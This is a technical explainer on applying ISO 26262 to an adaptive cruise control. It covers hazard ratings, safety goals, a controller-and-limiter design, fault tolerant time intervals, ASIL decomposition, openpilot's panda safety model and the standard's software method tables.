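The following example ratings are for a passenger car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) on a dry motorway. The example assumes that the brakes are outside the item and that the brake pedal works. ISO 26262 requires the team to rate the item without its internal safety mechanisms, so the team cannot count on the ACC's own software to limit a faulty command.

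Suppose the ACC brakes at 8 m/s² on a clear road, with another car 30 metres behind. The driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard. By then the ACC vehicle is 12 m/s (43 km/h) slower and 21 metres ahead, and the cars collide 1.75 seconds later with the same speed difference. If the team regards this as medium speed, the severity is S3. Cars follow each other this closely on almost every motorway drive, so the exposure is E4. Many drivers leave more room or react faster, which could justify C2. The sum is 9, which gives ASIL C. A team that regards 43 km/h as low speed would choose S2 and get ASIL B.

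If the ACC vehicle accelerates unintentionally, its driver has to prevent the collision. Suppose the vehicle ahead is 50 metres away and travelling at 26 m/s, and a fault makes the ACC vehicle accelerate at 3 m/s². Without intervention, it hits the vehicle ahead after 4.6 seconds with a speed difference of about 18 m/s. The severity is S3, and the exposure is E4 because drivers catch up with slower traffic on almost every drive. A driver who brakes after 3 seconds can avoid the collision by decelerating at only 3.4 m/s². Most drivers would manage that, but the car is doing the opposite of what they expect, so a controllability rating of C2 is plausible, which again gives ASIL C.

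For loss of braking, suppose the ACC vehicle is following at 60 metres when the vehicle ahead brakes at 3.5 m/s² until it stops, and the ACC does not request braking. If the driver does not intervene, the cars collide after 5.9 seconds with a speed difference of about 20 m/s, so the severity is S3. Traffic ahead brakes on almost every drive, so the exposure is E4. The driver can see the brake lights and has more time than in the previous event. Braking at 6.6 m/s² prevents the collision even if it starts after 4 seconds, so the controllability is C1. The three ratings add up to 8, which gives ASIL B.

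A change in a single class is enough to move this last rating anywhere from A to D.

| Assumption | Classes | Sum | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | S3, E4, C1 | 8 | B |
| More drivers react too late | S3, E4, C2 | 9 | C |
| The brakes are part of the item and the pedal fails too | S3, E4, C3 | 10 | D |
| The situation includes a wet road | S3, E3, C1 | 7 | A |
| The speed is lower and survival is probable | S2, E4, C1 | 7 | A |

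The design of neighbouring systems can also change a rating. Becker and colleagues explain that ISO 26262 allows a team to consider external measures when it assesses controllability, provided that they are independent of the item. In the example of unintended braking, if the brake controller is outside the item and rejects any ACC request above 3.5 m/s², the driver behind needs to brake at only about 4 m/s² to avoid a collision. That could justify a controllability rating of C1 and lower the ASIL from C to B. The same limit inside the ACC software would not count, because the fault that causes the braking might also disable the limit.

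### From ratings to safety goals

The team writes at least one safety goal for each hazardous event with an ASIL. A goal states what the vehicle must or must not do, but not how to achieve it. For example, "the ACC shall not cause excessive braking" mentions neither radar nor software. A goal that covers several events takes the highest ASIL among them. If unintended braking is ASIL C on a motorway and ASIL A in town, a goal covering both is ASIL C. Requirements derived from the goal inherit this rating. The team also considers a safe state and a time limit for reaching it, which the next section covers.

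Becker and colleagues wrote twelve safety goals for the ACC on the bus.

| Hazard | Safety goal | ASIL |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive propulsion | Prevent excessive propulsion | C |
| Insufficient propulsion | Provide the correct level of propulsion | QM |
| Loss of propulsion | Prevent the stop-and-go function from shutting off the engine while moving | B |
| Movement in the wrong direction | Ensure that the bus moves in the intended direction | A |
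| Excessive braking | Prevent excessive braking | C |
| Insufficient braking | Provide the correct level of braking | B |
| Loss of braking | Prevent loss of braking | C |
| Rolling away | Prevent rolling away; prevent unintended motion (two goals) | QM |
| Motion with the passenger door open | Prevent continued motion while the door is open | A |
| Improper handover between driver and ACC | Ensure that the driver can override the ACC | A |
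| Improper handover between driver and ACC | Show the driver the status of the ACC | QM |

These goals are not yet precise enough to test. Becker and colleagues define propulsion and braking as excessive when they exceed the design intent by an amount still to be determined. On a bus, that amount depends on how much acceleration a standing passenger can withstand. They cite early research in which standing passengers without support lost their balance at an average deceleration of 0.13 g, about 1.3 m/s². Seated car passengers with seat belts can tolerate more, so a carmaker could choose a higher figure.

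The ASIL C assigned to the goal for loss of braking is weak evidence for the third example above. The explanation of that goal concerns failures that prevent the ACC from stopping the bus "when at zero speed", such as a delay in switching off the engine, and does not discuss the vehicle ahead braking at speed. The goal for insufficient braking, rated ASIL B, is closer to the example.

### How published ratings compare

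*Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System* (Varadarajan, Oosthoek and colleagues, 2016) rates the hazards of a conventional cruise control. The table compares the paper's ratings with those for the bus and with the ranges in SAE J2980. The SAE ranges apply to a car's engine, brakes and other basic systems, not specifically to ACC.

| Hazard | ACC on a bus | Conventional cruise control | SAE J2980, cars |
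|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive propulsion | C | C | B to C |
| Insufficient propulsion | QM | – | QM |
| Loss of propulsion | B | QM | – |
| Excessive braking or deceleration | C | C | B to C |
| Insufficient braking | B | – | QM to D |

The analyses agree best on excessive propulsion, although they considered different accidents. Becker and colleagues rated it ASIL C because the bus could very likely hit a pedestrian or cyclist at more than 30 mph (48 km/h). For an automatic parking system on the same bus, the same hazard is only ASIL A, because the bus is moving slowly and the driver has more time to react. Varadarajan and colleagues attribute their C rating mainly to high exposure, since people often use cruise control on motorways and city roads.

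A city bus is near pedestrians and cyclists more often than a car is, and its size makes a collision more severe. However, bus drivers are professionally trained, and Becker and colleagues took this into account in their ratings. A malfunction that fewer than 90 percent of ordinary drivers could control (C3) might be C2 for trained ones, which lowers the ASIL by one level. These effects roughly cancelled out. Standing or unbelted passengers affected the ratings less than the team had expected, because the collisions with pedestrians and cyclists were worse than the falls inside the bus.

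The SAE J2980 range for insufficient braking is wide mostly because it includes failures of the brake system itself, in which the car may not respond to the pedal. If only the ACC fails to brake, the driver can still brake. The two ratings for loss of propulsion also concern different events. On the bus, the engine shuts off while the vehicle is moving. In the cruise control model, the system stops supplying power and the car slows gently until the driver presses the accelerator.

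Varadarajan and colleagues' C rating for unintended deceleration is harder to explain. Their cruise control cannot apply the brakes, so the car slows only by engine braking and air resistance. The driver behind therefore has much more time to react than in the 8 m/s² example above, although the brake lights stay off. The paper does not list the severity, exposure and controllability classes for each event, so readers cannot tell which one led to the C.

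They also tested their analysis in a simulation by feeding the controller a false speed. A reading that was too low made the car accelerate, and one that was too high made it slow down, which confirms that the malfunction leads to the hazard. They suggest that such simulations could justify a lower ASIL if the effect is milder than the team assumed. But their model covered only straight, dry roads at medium speed and included no people who could react or be injured.

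### How reliable the ratings are

Two competent teams can rate the same event differently. Polinori and colleagues followed the standard's definitions and still described their ratings as "subjective to the party performing the safety analysis". In the unintended braking example, the choice between B and C depended on whether 43 km/h is a low or a medium speed.

Teams bring their hazard ratings closer together mainly by using the injury scale, the exposure tables and guidelines such as SAE J2980. Polinori and colleagues also drew on industry bodies and members of SAE committees when they compiled their list of hazards. Controllability, however, remains largely a matter of judgement unless someone tests it with drivers, and such tests can require many participants. To show with 95 percent confidence that at least 90 percent of drivers can control a malfunction, a team needs 29 randomly chosen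 drivers who all succeed, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. To show the same for 99 percent, the limit for C1, it needs 299.

A team can also lower a rating by describing the situation too narrowly. Unintended braking on a motorway was S3, E4 and C2, which gives ASIL C. If the team considers only wet motorways, the exposure falls to E3 and the rating to ASIL B. On snow, the exposure is E2 and the rating ASIL A, if the other classes stay the same. Becker and colleagues described bus journeys for ACC by speed, traffic, weather, light, passengers and other features. Their list would allow 31,104 combinations, almost all of them rare. Rating each combination separately could split a common danger into thousands of events rated QM.

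Under ISO 26262, situations must be detailed enough to rate but broad enough to avoid an inappropriately low ASIL. Varadarajan and colleagues kept their situations broad for this reason. They also warn that needlessly high ratings make development slower and more expensive, and argue that a team should consider how rarely the malfunction itself occurs. That last argument does not fit the standard's definition of exposure, which covers only the situation. Their stronger point is that cars seldom travel at high speed on city roads. A team should therefore not combine the exposure of ordinary city driving with the severity of a high-speed crash.

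Average exposure can also mislead. Crossing a railway line may be rare for most drivers, but a bus whose route includes a level crossing does it several times a day. Becker and colleagues found no guidance on this in ISO 26262 and used national averages. They left open whether a system's ASIL might need to vary by region. The same problem arises with a car whose owner commutes over an icy mountain pass all winter, and a carmaker cannot know in advance who will buy the car.

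The ratings also depend heavily on the driver. ISO 26262 assumes that the driver is fit to drive and has the necessary training. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (Mohan, 2018) describes the human driver as the usual fallback for failures that engineers did not anticipate. But with ACC, the driver no longer has to operate the pedals and may pay less attention. In the example of unintended acceleration, braking at 3.4 m/s² was enough after 3 seconds, but after 4 seconds the driver would need 12.8 m/s², which is more than an ordinary car's brakes can achieve. If enough drivers took that long to brake, the controllability class would be C3 and the rating ASIL D.

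The usual defence of this assumption is that the driver can overrule the system. Salem and colleagues explain that the driver's abilities have substituted for an explicit limit on risk, and that this approach has led to general acceptance of driver assistance. The approach stops working when the car no longer needs an attentive driver. For such cars, Schildbach expects controllability to rise generally to C3. ISO 26262 also requires the team to consider foreseeable misuse, so the team cannot assume that every driver is watching the road. Becker and colleagues gave credit for driver training in their ratings, but they advise manufacturers to build safety measures into the system rather than rely primarily on more training.

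### HARA drafted with a language model

A HARA involves a lot of repetitive text, which makes it an obvious task for language models. Abbaspour, Arab and Mousavi (2024), in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI*, tested this on automatic emergency braking. Two groups of four safety engineers did the same task, one by hand and the other with a generative AI model. The model drafted the functions, malfunctions, hazardous scenarios, ratings and safety goals in turn, and the engineers corrected the draft at each step. The group with AI took 20 hours, compared with 100 for the manual group. Abbaspour and colleagues put its coverage of the hazards at 100 percent, compared with 80 percent for the manual group.

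The time saving is large, and language models have improved a great deal since 2024. The coverage figures are less convincing, because Abbaspour and colleagues do not explain how they established the complete list of hazards. With only one group for each method, differences between the engineers could also account for part of the result. The abstract lists error rates as a measure, but the results do not include any.

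The published tables do allow a partial check. The model and its supervisors listed 19 malfunctions and identified a hazardous scenario for 18 of them. The exception was braking that stops too late, although a car that keeps braking after the danger has passed could be hit from behind. The engineers reviewed every step, yet the paper reports full coverage. A simple script that checks whether each malfunction has a scenario would have found the gap.

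Abbaspour and colleagues give ASIL D to a failure to detect an obstacle at motorway speed, while Becker and colleagues rated the loss of automatic emergency braking on a bus as ASIL C. Only the combination of S3, E4 and C3 results in D. E4 is correct if the situation is "driving on a motorway", which happens on many journeys. If it is "heading for an obstacle while the driver fails to brake", E2 or even E1 is more realistic, and the rating falls to B or A. Abbaspour and colleagues report only the final ASIL for each scenario, so a reviewer cannot tell which situation the model and the engineers rated.

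## From safety goals to software safety requirements

A safety goal is too general to program. "The ACC shall not cause unintended acceleration", which has ASIL C in the earlier motorway example, does not specify which values to check or how fast to react. The team derives the software requirements from the goal in stages. It first writes functional safety requirements, which describe safe behaviour without specifying a technology, then turns them into technical safety requirements for a particular design, and finally into separate requirements for hardware and software. The goal's ASIL carries over at each stage, and a requirement that helps meet several others takes the highest ASIL among them, as Schildbach explains.

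### The functional safety concept and the safe state

The functional safety concept contains the functional safety requirements and assigns them to parts of the item, according to the ISO 26262 definition that Mohan reproduces. For this goal, it could include the following requirements.

| No. | Functional safety requirement | ASIL |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | At motorway speed, the ACC shall never request more than 2 m/s² of acceleration | C |
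| F2 | The ACC shall not request acceleration while the clearance is below the selected time gap and shrinking | C |
| F3 | If the ACC violates F2, it shall enter the safe state before the fault becomes dangerous | C |
| F4 | The driver shall be able to cancel any request by pressing the brake pedal | C |

F1 uses the ISO 15622 limit for speeds above 20 m/s. It gives the driver a better chance of coping with a wrong command, but does not prevent one. In the earlier example of unintended acceleration at 3 m/s², a driver who braked after 4 seconds had to brake at 12.8 m/s². With acceleration capped at 2 m/s², the same driver needs to brake at only 4 m/s². F2 deals with smaller errors, such as the swapped sign from the first section, which produced an acceleration of 1.1 m/s² that F1 permits.

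The safe state is an operating mode without unreasonable risk that the ACC enters after a fault. For their conventional cruise control, Varadarajan and colleagues chose the state "Disengaged", in which the system returns throttle control to the driver. An ACC also brakes, so switching it off completely could cause a loss of braking. In a better safe state for this goal, the ACC requests no acceleration, continues any braking already under way and warns the driver. This resembles the ISO 15622 reaction to a sensor failure.

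According to Schildbach, ISO 26262 tacitly assumes that functions are "fail-silent", meaning that the car is safe once the faulty function is off. With ACC, this holds only if the driver takes over. Becker and colleagues note that a city bus may need more time than a car to come to a safe stop after a failure because its stopping distance is longer.

### A complex controller checked by a simple limiter

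The main controller of an ACC may depend on camera images, neural networks and predictions of traffic, which makes it hard to develop to ASIL C. A common solution is to put a much smaller program, the limiter, between the controller and the rest of the car. The limiter cannot follow traffic. It only checks each command against a few rules:

1. If the command exceeds 2 m/s², reduce it to 2 m/s².
2. If the command is positive although the clearance is too short and the vehicle ahead is slower, count a violation. After three in a row, enter the safe state.
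3. If the driver is pressing the brake pedal, block any acceleration.

The second rule never interferes with the simple controller from the first section when that controller works correctly. If the clearance is too short and the vehicle ahead is slower, both terms of the controller's formula are negative, so the controller brakes. With the swapped sign, the controller can accelerate in this situation, and the limiter intervenes.

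Engine control uses a similar arrangement called the E-Gas monitoring concept. Level 1 controls the engine, level 2 checks whether the resulting torque is permissible, and level 3 checks that the processor itself is working. AUTOSAR (2024), a partnership of carmakers and suppliers, describes how to build this concept on its standard software platform for vehicle controllers. The monitoring software gets direct access to the raw inputs, so it does not have to rely on values the main program has already processed.

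### The fault tolerant time interval

The limiter must act before the fault becomes dangerous. ISO 26262 defines the fault tolerant time interval as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts.

Suppose a fault causes an unwanted acceleration of 2 m/s², the most that the limiter lets through. If both vehicles were travelling at the same speed, the clearance shrinks by ½at². That is 0.04 metres after 0.2 seconds, 0.25 metres after 0.5 seconds and 1 metre after 1 second. If the ACC vehicle was already approaching at a closing speed of Δv, the loss is

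loss of clearance = Δv × t + ½at²

The table applies this formula to a car at 30 m/s with a clearance of 24 metres, the minimum for a time gap of 0.8 seconds. The last column shows how long the fault can last before a collision becomes unavoidable. These times assume that the vehicle ahead keeps its speed and that the driver brakes at 8 m/s², starting 1.5 seconds after the ACC stops accelerating.

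| Closing speed at the start | Loss after 0.2 s | Loss after 0.5 s | Loss after 1 s | Longest tolerable fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0.04 m | 0.25 m | 1 m | 3.3 s |
| 4 m/s | 0.84 m | 2.25 m | 5 m | 1.7 s |
| 8 m/s | 1.64 m | 4.25 m | 9 m | 0.58 s |

At a closing speed of 8 m/s, most of the lost distance comes from that speed rather than from the unwanted acceleration. But a working ACC would have reduced the closing speed. If it would have braked at 3.5 m/s², the fault makes the gap shorter by ½ × 5.5 × t² than it would otherwise have been, or 0.69 metres after half a second.

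These intervals depend on when the team considers the hazardous event to begin. If the team chose the collision itself, the interval in the first row would be 4.9 seconds. A limiter that acted then would be useless, because the vehicles would already be touching and the ACC vehicle would be 9.8 m/s faster. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) says that engineers can definitively record when a fault occurs, but currently rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) says that ISO 26262 asks teams to identify and divide the interval but gives very little guidance on how. ISO's table of contents for Part 10 of the 2018 edition does list a clause on the subject. *Leveraging Risk Tolerances and Simple Kinematics to Quantify Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*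 (2021) proposes using basic equations of motion to calculate the intervals for commercial trucks, which is the approach used here.

Detecting the fault and reacting to it must together fit within the interval. Suppose the team takes a closing speed of 8 m/s as its worst case and rounds 0.58 seconds down to 500 milliseconds. If the message needs 200 milliseconds to reach the engine and reduce the torque, 300 milliseconds remain for detection. The limiter reacts only after three violations, so that a single corrupted reading does not trigger it. Because the fault may begin just after a check, detection can take three full cycles, so a cycle of 100 milliseconds would meet the limit but leave no margin.

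With a cycle of 20 milliseconds, the limiter detects the fault within 60 milliseconds and the car reaches the safe state within 260, which leaves a reserve for radar delays. Halving the cycle again would save another 30 milliseconds, during which the cars come about 24 centimetres closer. The choice of worst case matters far more than the cycle time. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the longest tolerable fault is about 170 milliseconds, so even an instantaneous check would be too late, because the reaction alone takes 200 milliseconds.

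Texas Instruments, which makes microcontrollers for vehicles, applies the same reasoning to E-Gas. The level 2 and level 3 checks must run often enough for the chip to detect a fault and reach a safe state within the interval.

### The technical safety concept and the software requirement

The technical safety concept applies the functional requirements to a specific design. In this example, the limiter runs on the ACC controller and receives the clearance from the radar and the car's speed from the wheel sensors. The engine controller ignores old or corrupted requests for acceleration. The team then assigns each technical requirement to hardware, software or both.

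The hardware needs a processor that can keep programs apart in memory and a separate watchdog circuit that restarts the processor if the software stops responding. The hardware's random failures are measured against a numerical target, which Schildbach gives as 100 FIT (failures per billion hours) for ASIL B and C and 10 FIT for ASIL D.

One of the software safety requirements could look like this.

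| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | SW-12 |
| Requirement | Every 20 ms, the limiter shall check whether the command is positive while the clearance is below the selected time gap and the vehicle ahead is slower. After three consecutive violations, it shall block acceleration, pass on braking commands and report a fault. |
| ASIL | C |
| Derived from | Technical requirement T-5, functional requirements F2 and F3, safety goal on unintended acceleration |
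| Safe state | No acceleration from the ACC, braking continues, driver warned |
| Time limit | Detection within 60 ms, safe state within 500 ms of the fault |
| Assigned to | Limiter software |

A programmer can implement this and a tester can check it. The "derived from" field makes the requirement traceable in both directions. If the limiter fails its timing test, the team can see which safety goal is at risk. If the team changes its worst case to a closing speed of 10 m/s, it can follow the links down to find that SW-12 and the reaction time both need revision.

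### ASIL decomposition

Without further measures, the main controller would inherit ASIL C along with the limiter. ASIL decomposition lets a team divide a requirement between redundant parts and develop some of them less strictly. Part 9 of ISO 26262 permits the following splits.

| Original ASIL | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C + A, B + B, or D + QM |
| C | B + A, or C + QM |
| B | A + A, or B + QM |
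| A | A + QM |

The natural split here is C + QM. The limiter carries the full ASIL C, and the complex controller needs only ordinary quality management for this safety goal. The team writes these ratings as C(C) and QM(C) to keep the original ASIL visible. The split does not change the hardware target. The controller may still need a higher rating for another safety goal, such as preventing loss of braking, because the limiter can block acceleration but cannot brake when the controller fails to.

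Under Schildbach's two conditions, each part must be able to satisfy the original requirement by itself, and the parts must be sufficiently independent. A limiter that only caps acceleration at 2 m/s² does not meet the first condition if the goal also forbids smaller unwanted accelerations. The team would have to add a rule like the one in SW-12, or define the goal so that it allows unwanted accelerations a driver can easily correct.

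Independence means that a failure of one part does not cause the other to fail, and that no single cause disables both. A shared power supply, clock, sensor or compiler could disable both, as could a mistake in a requirement that both programs implement. Having two teams write the same program separately is not enough, because studies cited by Schildbach found that programs from independent teams were likely to contain the same errors. A limiter is less likely to share the controller's errors because it does a different and much simpler job.

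### Freedom from interference

The controller and the limiter often share a processor. According to AUTOSAR, ISO 26262 then requires the team either to develop all the software to the highest ASIL of any part, or to ensure freedom from interference, which means that a fault in a part with less strict requirements cannot disturb a part with stricter ones. The team must consider faults that affect memory, timing and execution, and the exchange of data.

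Suppose the tracking software writes too many radar echoes into a list and overwrites the limiter's bound of 2 with 20. To prevent this, the team places the two programs in separate areas of memory, and a memory protection unit in the processor blocks each program from writing to the other's area. AUTOSAR lists several gaps in this protection. Programs in the same area can still corrupt each other, and "trusted" software can write anywhere. If the protection unit belongs to one processor core, it does not control the other cores or hardware that copies data directly.

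In a tunnel full of echoes, the tracking software might take so long that the limiter does not run in time. The operating system can give each task a time budget and stop any task that exceeds it. A watchdog program also checks that the limiter reports at the expected rate. AUTOSAR offers another check that measures the time between two points in a program, but it runs only when the program reaches the second point. If the limiter hangs between the two points, this check detects nothing, so the team also needs the watchdog.

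A clearance value passes through the car's network and several layers of software before it reaches the limiter. On the way, a message can get lost, change or arrive twice. The sender therefore adds a checksum and a counter to each message. If the counter stops increasing, the limiter must treat the clearance as out of date. This end-to-end protection works even if the software in between has a low ASIL, but it cannot detect a wrong distance measurement from the radar.

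AUTOSAR warns that using its platform does not imply compliance with ISO 26262, and that engineers can still build unsafe systems with its safety mechanisms. *Freedom from Interference Challenges for Adaptive Autosar Based Platform* (2025) finds robust mechanisms in the classic version of AUTOSAR but significant challenges in the adaptive version, which is meant for the more powerful computers that complex perception software needs.

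### How the limiter can fail

A limiter can be fully protected from the controller and still fail along with it. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 30 m/s with a clearance of 50 metres, but the radar reports 100. With a time gap of 2 seconds, the required clearance is 60 metres, so the controller computes 0.05 × (100 − 60) = +2 m/s². The limiter accepts this command because it does not exceed the cap and the reported clearance is more than 60 metres. The car accelerates towards the vehicle ahead even though the memory protection, the watchdog and the checksum all work as intended.

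*Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021) found a real case of this kind in openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system, by searching in simulation for situations in which the software combines camera and radar data wrongly. Openpilot's forward collision warning was on throughout, but none of the errors triggered it, as would be expected of a warning based on the same wrong data. To avoid this weakness, the limiter needs either a second source for the clearance that does not share the radar's faults or a radar signal that itself meets ASIL C.

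The bound can also be wrong. For example, an engineer might apply the ISO 15622 limit for low speeds, 4 m/s², at all speeds. In the example with a clearance of 50 metres and a closing speed of 4 m/s, the car would then be only 2 metres from the vehicle ahead after 4 seconds and closing at 20 m/s. The limiter would still meet its requirement and pass a test based on it. Units can cause a similar mistake, because car networks transmit acceleration as a coded number whose scale may differ between models.

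### openpilot as a public example

Carmakers rarely publish their safety concepts, but the company comma.ai publishes the code of its driver assistance system, openpilot. The company's device connects to a car's network and takes over ACC and lane centring. According to *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025), openpilot supports more than 300 car models and has over 10,000 users, who have driven more than 100 million miles with it.

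Comma.ai's documentation page *Safety* sets two main safety requirements for openpilot, derived from a hazard analysis. The driver must always be able to retake control immediately with the brake pedal or the cancel button. The car must also not change its trajectory too quickly for the driver to react safely. Neither requirement covers whether openpilot follows traffic correctly.

A separate microcontroller called the panda enforces both requirements. It sits between openpilot's main computer and the car. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a comma.ai blog post, explains that a variable named "controls_allowed" determines whether control messages may pass. Switching on cruise control sets it, and cancelling cruise control or pressing the brake clears it. The panda also limits the content of the messages. According to comma.ai's *opendbc*, the code library containing the safety software,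 the panda starts in a silent mode and sends nothing until the software selects a safety mode.

This is the controller-and-limiter architecture, with the limiter on its own chip. Comma.ai treats the software on the main computer as QM. Users can therefore change the neural network or the driving style without touching the functional safety code. If they change the safety code, *Safety* requires them to keep and pass the full set of safety tests and forbids them to use the openpilot trademark.

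comma.ai cites ISO 15622 and ISO 11270, the standard for lane keeping assistance, for its limits. The panda's limits have been 2 m/s² for acceleration and 3.5 m/s² for braking, which are the ISO 15622 limits for high speed. According to *Safety*, the car deviates 1 metre sideways after 0.9 seconds of maximum steering actuation, which corresponds to a steady sideways acceleration of about 2.5 m/s². After 1 second, an unwanted forward acceleration of 2 m/s² similarly puts the car 1 metre ahead of where it should be.

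One second gives a driver little time to react. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres on each side, so a deviation of 1 metre takes it over the line. If the driver needed 1.5 seconds to react and the sideways acceleration continued, the deviation would be about 2.8 metres. These limits therefore depend on an attentive driver, and openpilot monitors the driver and issues an alert when it detects distraction.

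The panda's limits are also much wider than normal driving requires. In *Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.longitudinal_planner*, the highest acceleration that openpilot plans falls from 1.6 m/s² at standstill to 0.6 m/s² at 40 m/s. At 30 m/s it is about 0.73 m/s², so a faulty command could be almost three times as high and still pass a limit of 2 m/s². The 1.1 m/s² command from the swapped sign would also pass. The panda's checks do not depend on perception, so a wrong clearance cannot affect them, but they also cannot detect a moderate acceleration at the wrong moment.

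Openpilot's safe state is simpler than the one in the example above. According to *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, "doing nothing is always a safe option" in a system that the driver must supervise. If openpilot stops braking behind a queue of traffic, the driver has to brake. This is consistent with the two safety requirements, but a carmaker whose safety goals cover loss of braking would need an additional measure.

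### Outside assessment of openpilot

*Safety* describes openpilot as developed "in good faith" to comply with US federal standards and says that comma.ai observes ISO 26262 guidelines. It names no outside assessor or certificate and gives no warranty of fitness for any purpose. Volunteers contribute most of the support for new car models, and according to *opendbc*, comma.ai itself does the final safety and quality validation. Anyone can inspect the published safety code, which is unusual in this industry, but publishing code is different from documenting an assessment against ISO 26262.

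Outsiders have tested how openpilot drives. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) mentions a Consumer Reports ranking that put openpilot ahead of 17 production systems. The ranking compares driver assistance systems in use, not their hazard analyses or safety requirements. *A Formal Safety Characterization of Advanced Driver Assist Systems* (2022) reports ten runs of openpilot in each of 48 simulated car-following scenarios. Runs with the same starting conditions sometimes ended safely and sometimes in a collision, although comma.ai does not design openpilot for emergency collision avoidance.

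The distance driven cannot replace an assessment either. ISO 26262 accepts a "proven in use" argument in exceptional cases, but Schildbach gives the permissible incident rate for ASIL C as 10 FIT, or one incident per 100 million hours. At an average of 30 mph, 100 million miles take about 3.3 million hours, which is far too little to demonstrate such a rate even without any incidents. The software has also changed many times during that time.

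## How the software must be designed, coded and tested

Part 6 of ISO 26262 covers the work that turns the technical safety concept into tested software on the ACC controller. Its phases form the lower part of the V-model. ISO last confirmed the 2018 edition in 2024.

### The phases and their documents

The table condenses the standard's own overview, as reproduced in *Efficient Development of Safe Automotive Software with ISO 26262 and ASPICE* (2022), Ansys' handbook for users of a modelling tool. A unit is the smallest piece of software that a team tests separately, usually a function or a few related functions.

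| Phase | Main input | Activity | Documents and other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | None | Choose the process, language, tools and guidelines | Description of the development environment |
| Software safety requirements | Technical safety requirements and concept, system design, hardware-software interface | Write the requirements and check them against the concept | Requirements specification, refined interface specification, verification report |
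| Architecture | Requirements and interface specifications | Divide the software into components and analyse how they could fail | Architectural design, safety analysis, dependent failure analysis, verification report |
| Unit design and coding | Architectural design, requirements | Design and write each unit | Unit design, code |
| Unit verification | Unit design, code, safety analysis | Review, analyse and test each unit | Verification specification and report |
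| Integration | Units, architectural design | Combine the units step by step and test them together | Complete embedded software, updated verification specification and report |
| Testing of the embedded software | Embedded software, requirements | Test the software in its target environment | Updated verification specification and report |

The limiter requirement from the previous section, SW-12, belongs in the requirements specification. It requires the limiter to block acceleration after three consecutive checks find the ACC accelerating although the clearance is too short and the vehicle ahead is slower. The interface specification adds details such as the format of the car's speed, which might be a whole number in tenths of a metre per second. A reviewer who compares SW-12 with the technical safety concept might notice that SW-12 does not cover a missing clearance message. The team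 would then have to add a requirement before anyone writes code.

In the architecture phase, the team works out what happens if a component's output is missing, late or wrong. In the dependent failure analysis, it looks for a single cause that could disable both the limiter and the controller. The team also chooses protective measures. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electronics industry association, describes one called double inverse storage. The limiter stores its bound of 2 m/s² together with a copy in which every bit is reversed. If faulty code overwrites the bound with 20, the two values no longer match and the limiter can react.

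Another measure protects the stack, the area of memory where functions keep their temporary data. The programmer places a known pattern at each end of the stack, and the software regularly checks that the patterns are intact. ZVEI warns that an overflow can skip the pattern and damage the memory behind it. Projects at ASIL C and D therefore typically need hardware memory protection.

ISO 26262 permits agile development, in which a team repeats short cycles of design, coding and testing instead of finishing each phase before starting the next. The team may not use agile development as a reason to leave out safety measures or documentation.

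### What the method tables demand

For most of these activities, Part 6 has a table that marks each method, for each ASIL, as highly recommended ("++"), recommended ("+"), or having no recommendation for or against ("o"). *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) counts 83 methods in the 2011 edition. It points out that this approach assumes sufficiently rigorous development will reduce errors to an acceptable level, rather than focusing on measuring how many remain.

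A table's numbering determines how binding its marks are. In a table numbered 1, 2, 3, all recommended and highly recommended methods apply, though a team may substitute a method from outside the table if it explains why the substitute meets the requirement. In a table numbered 1a, 1b, 1c, the team selects a suitable combination of methods, should prefer those with the higher mark, and must justify its selection. The tables on coding, unit verification and coverage all use letters, so even a method marked "++" in them is not compulsory.

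The 2018 edition gives teams more freedom than the previous edition. It accepts a single method from a lettered table if the team can justify it, and in a numbered table one good rationale can cover several omitted methods. Departing from a requirement is harder, because the team must show that the requirement does not apply to its project or give a rationale for not meeting it, and ISO 26262 requires an evaluation of that rationale.

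Suppose the team developing the ASIL C limiter wants to replace code inspection ("++") with pair programming ("+"), in which two programmers write the code together. The team would have to argue that the pair finds the same mistakes as an independent reviewer. That argument is difficult to make because both programmers may have misunderstood SW-12 in the same way.

The next table shows how the ratings change from ASIL A to D. Synopsys, which sells code checkers, reproduces the ratings for coding and unit verification. The coverage ratings, explained below, appear in material from Qt and other makers of test tools.

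| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a safer subset of the language | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| One entry and one exit point per function | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| No implicit type conversions | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| No recursion (functions that call themselves) | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Avoid or justify global variables | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Walk-through of the code | ++ | + | o | o |
| Inspection of the code | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
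| Control flow and data flow analysis | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Formal verification | o | o | + | + |
| Tests based on requirements | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Fault injection tests | + | + | + | ++ |
| Evaluation of memory and processor use | + | + | + | ++ |
| Statement coverage | ++ | ++ | + | + |
| Branch coverage | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Modified condition/decision coverage | + | + | + | ++ |

Some methods get lower marks as the ASIL rises because stricter ones replace them. For example, walk-throughs, in which the author leads colleagues through the code, give way to inspections, in which reviewers prepare separately and follow a formal procedure. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof, never gets more than a "+". Between ASIL C and D, the only rows here that change are those for fault injection, resource use and the strictest form of coverage.

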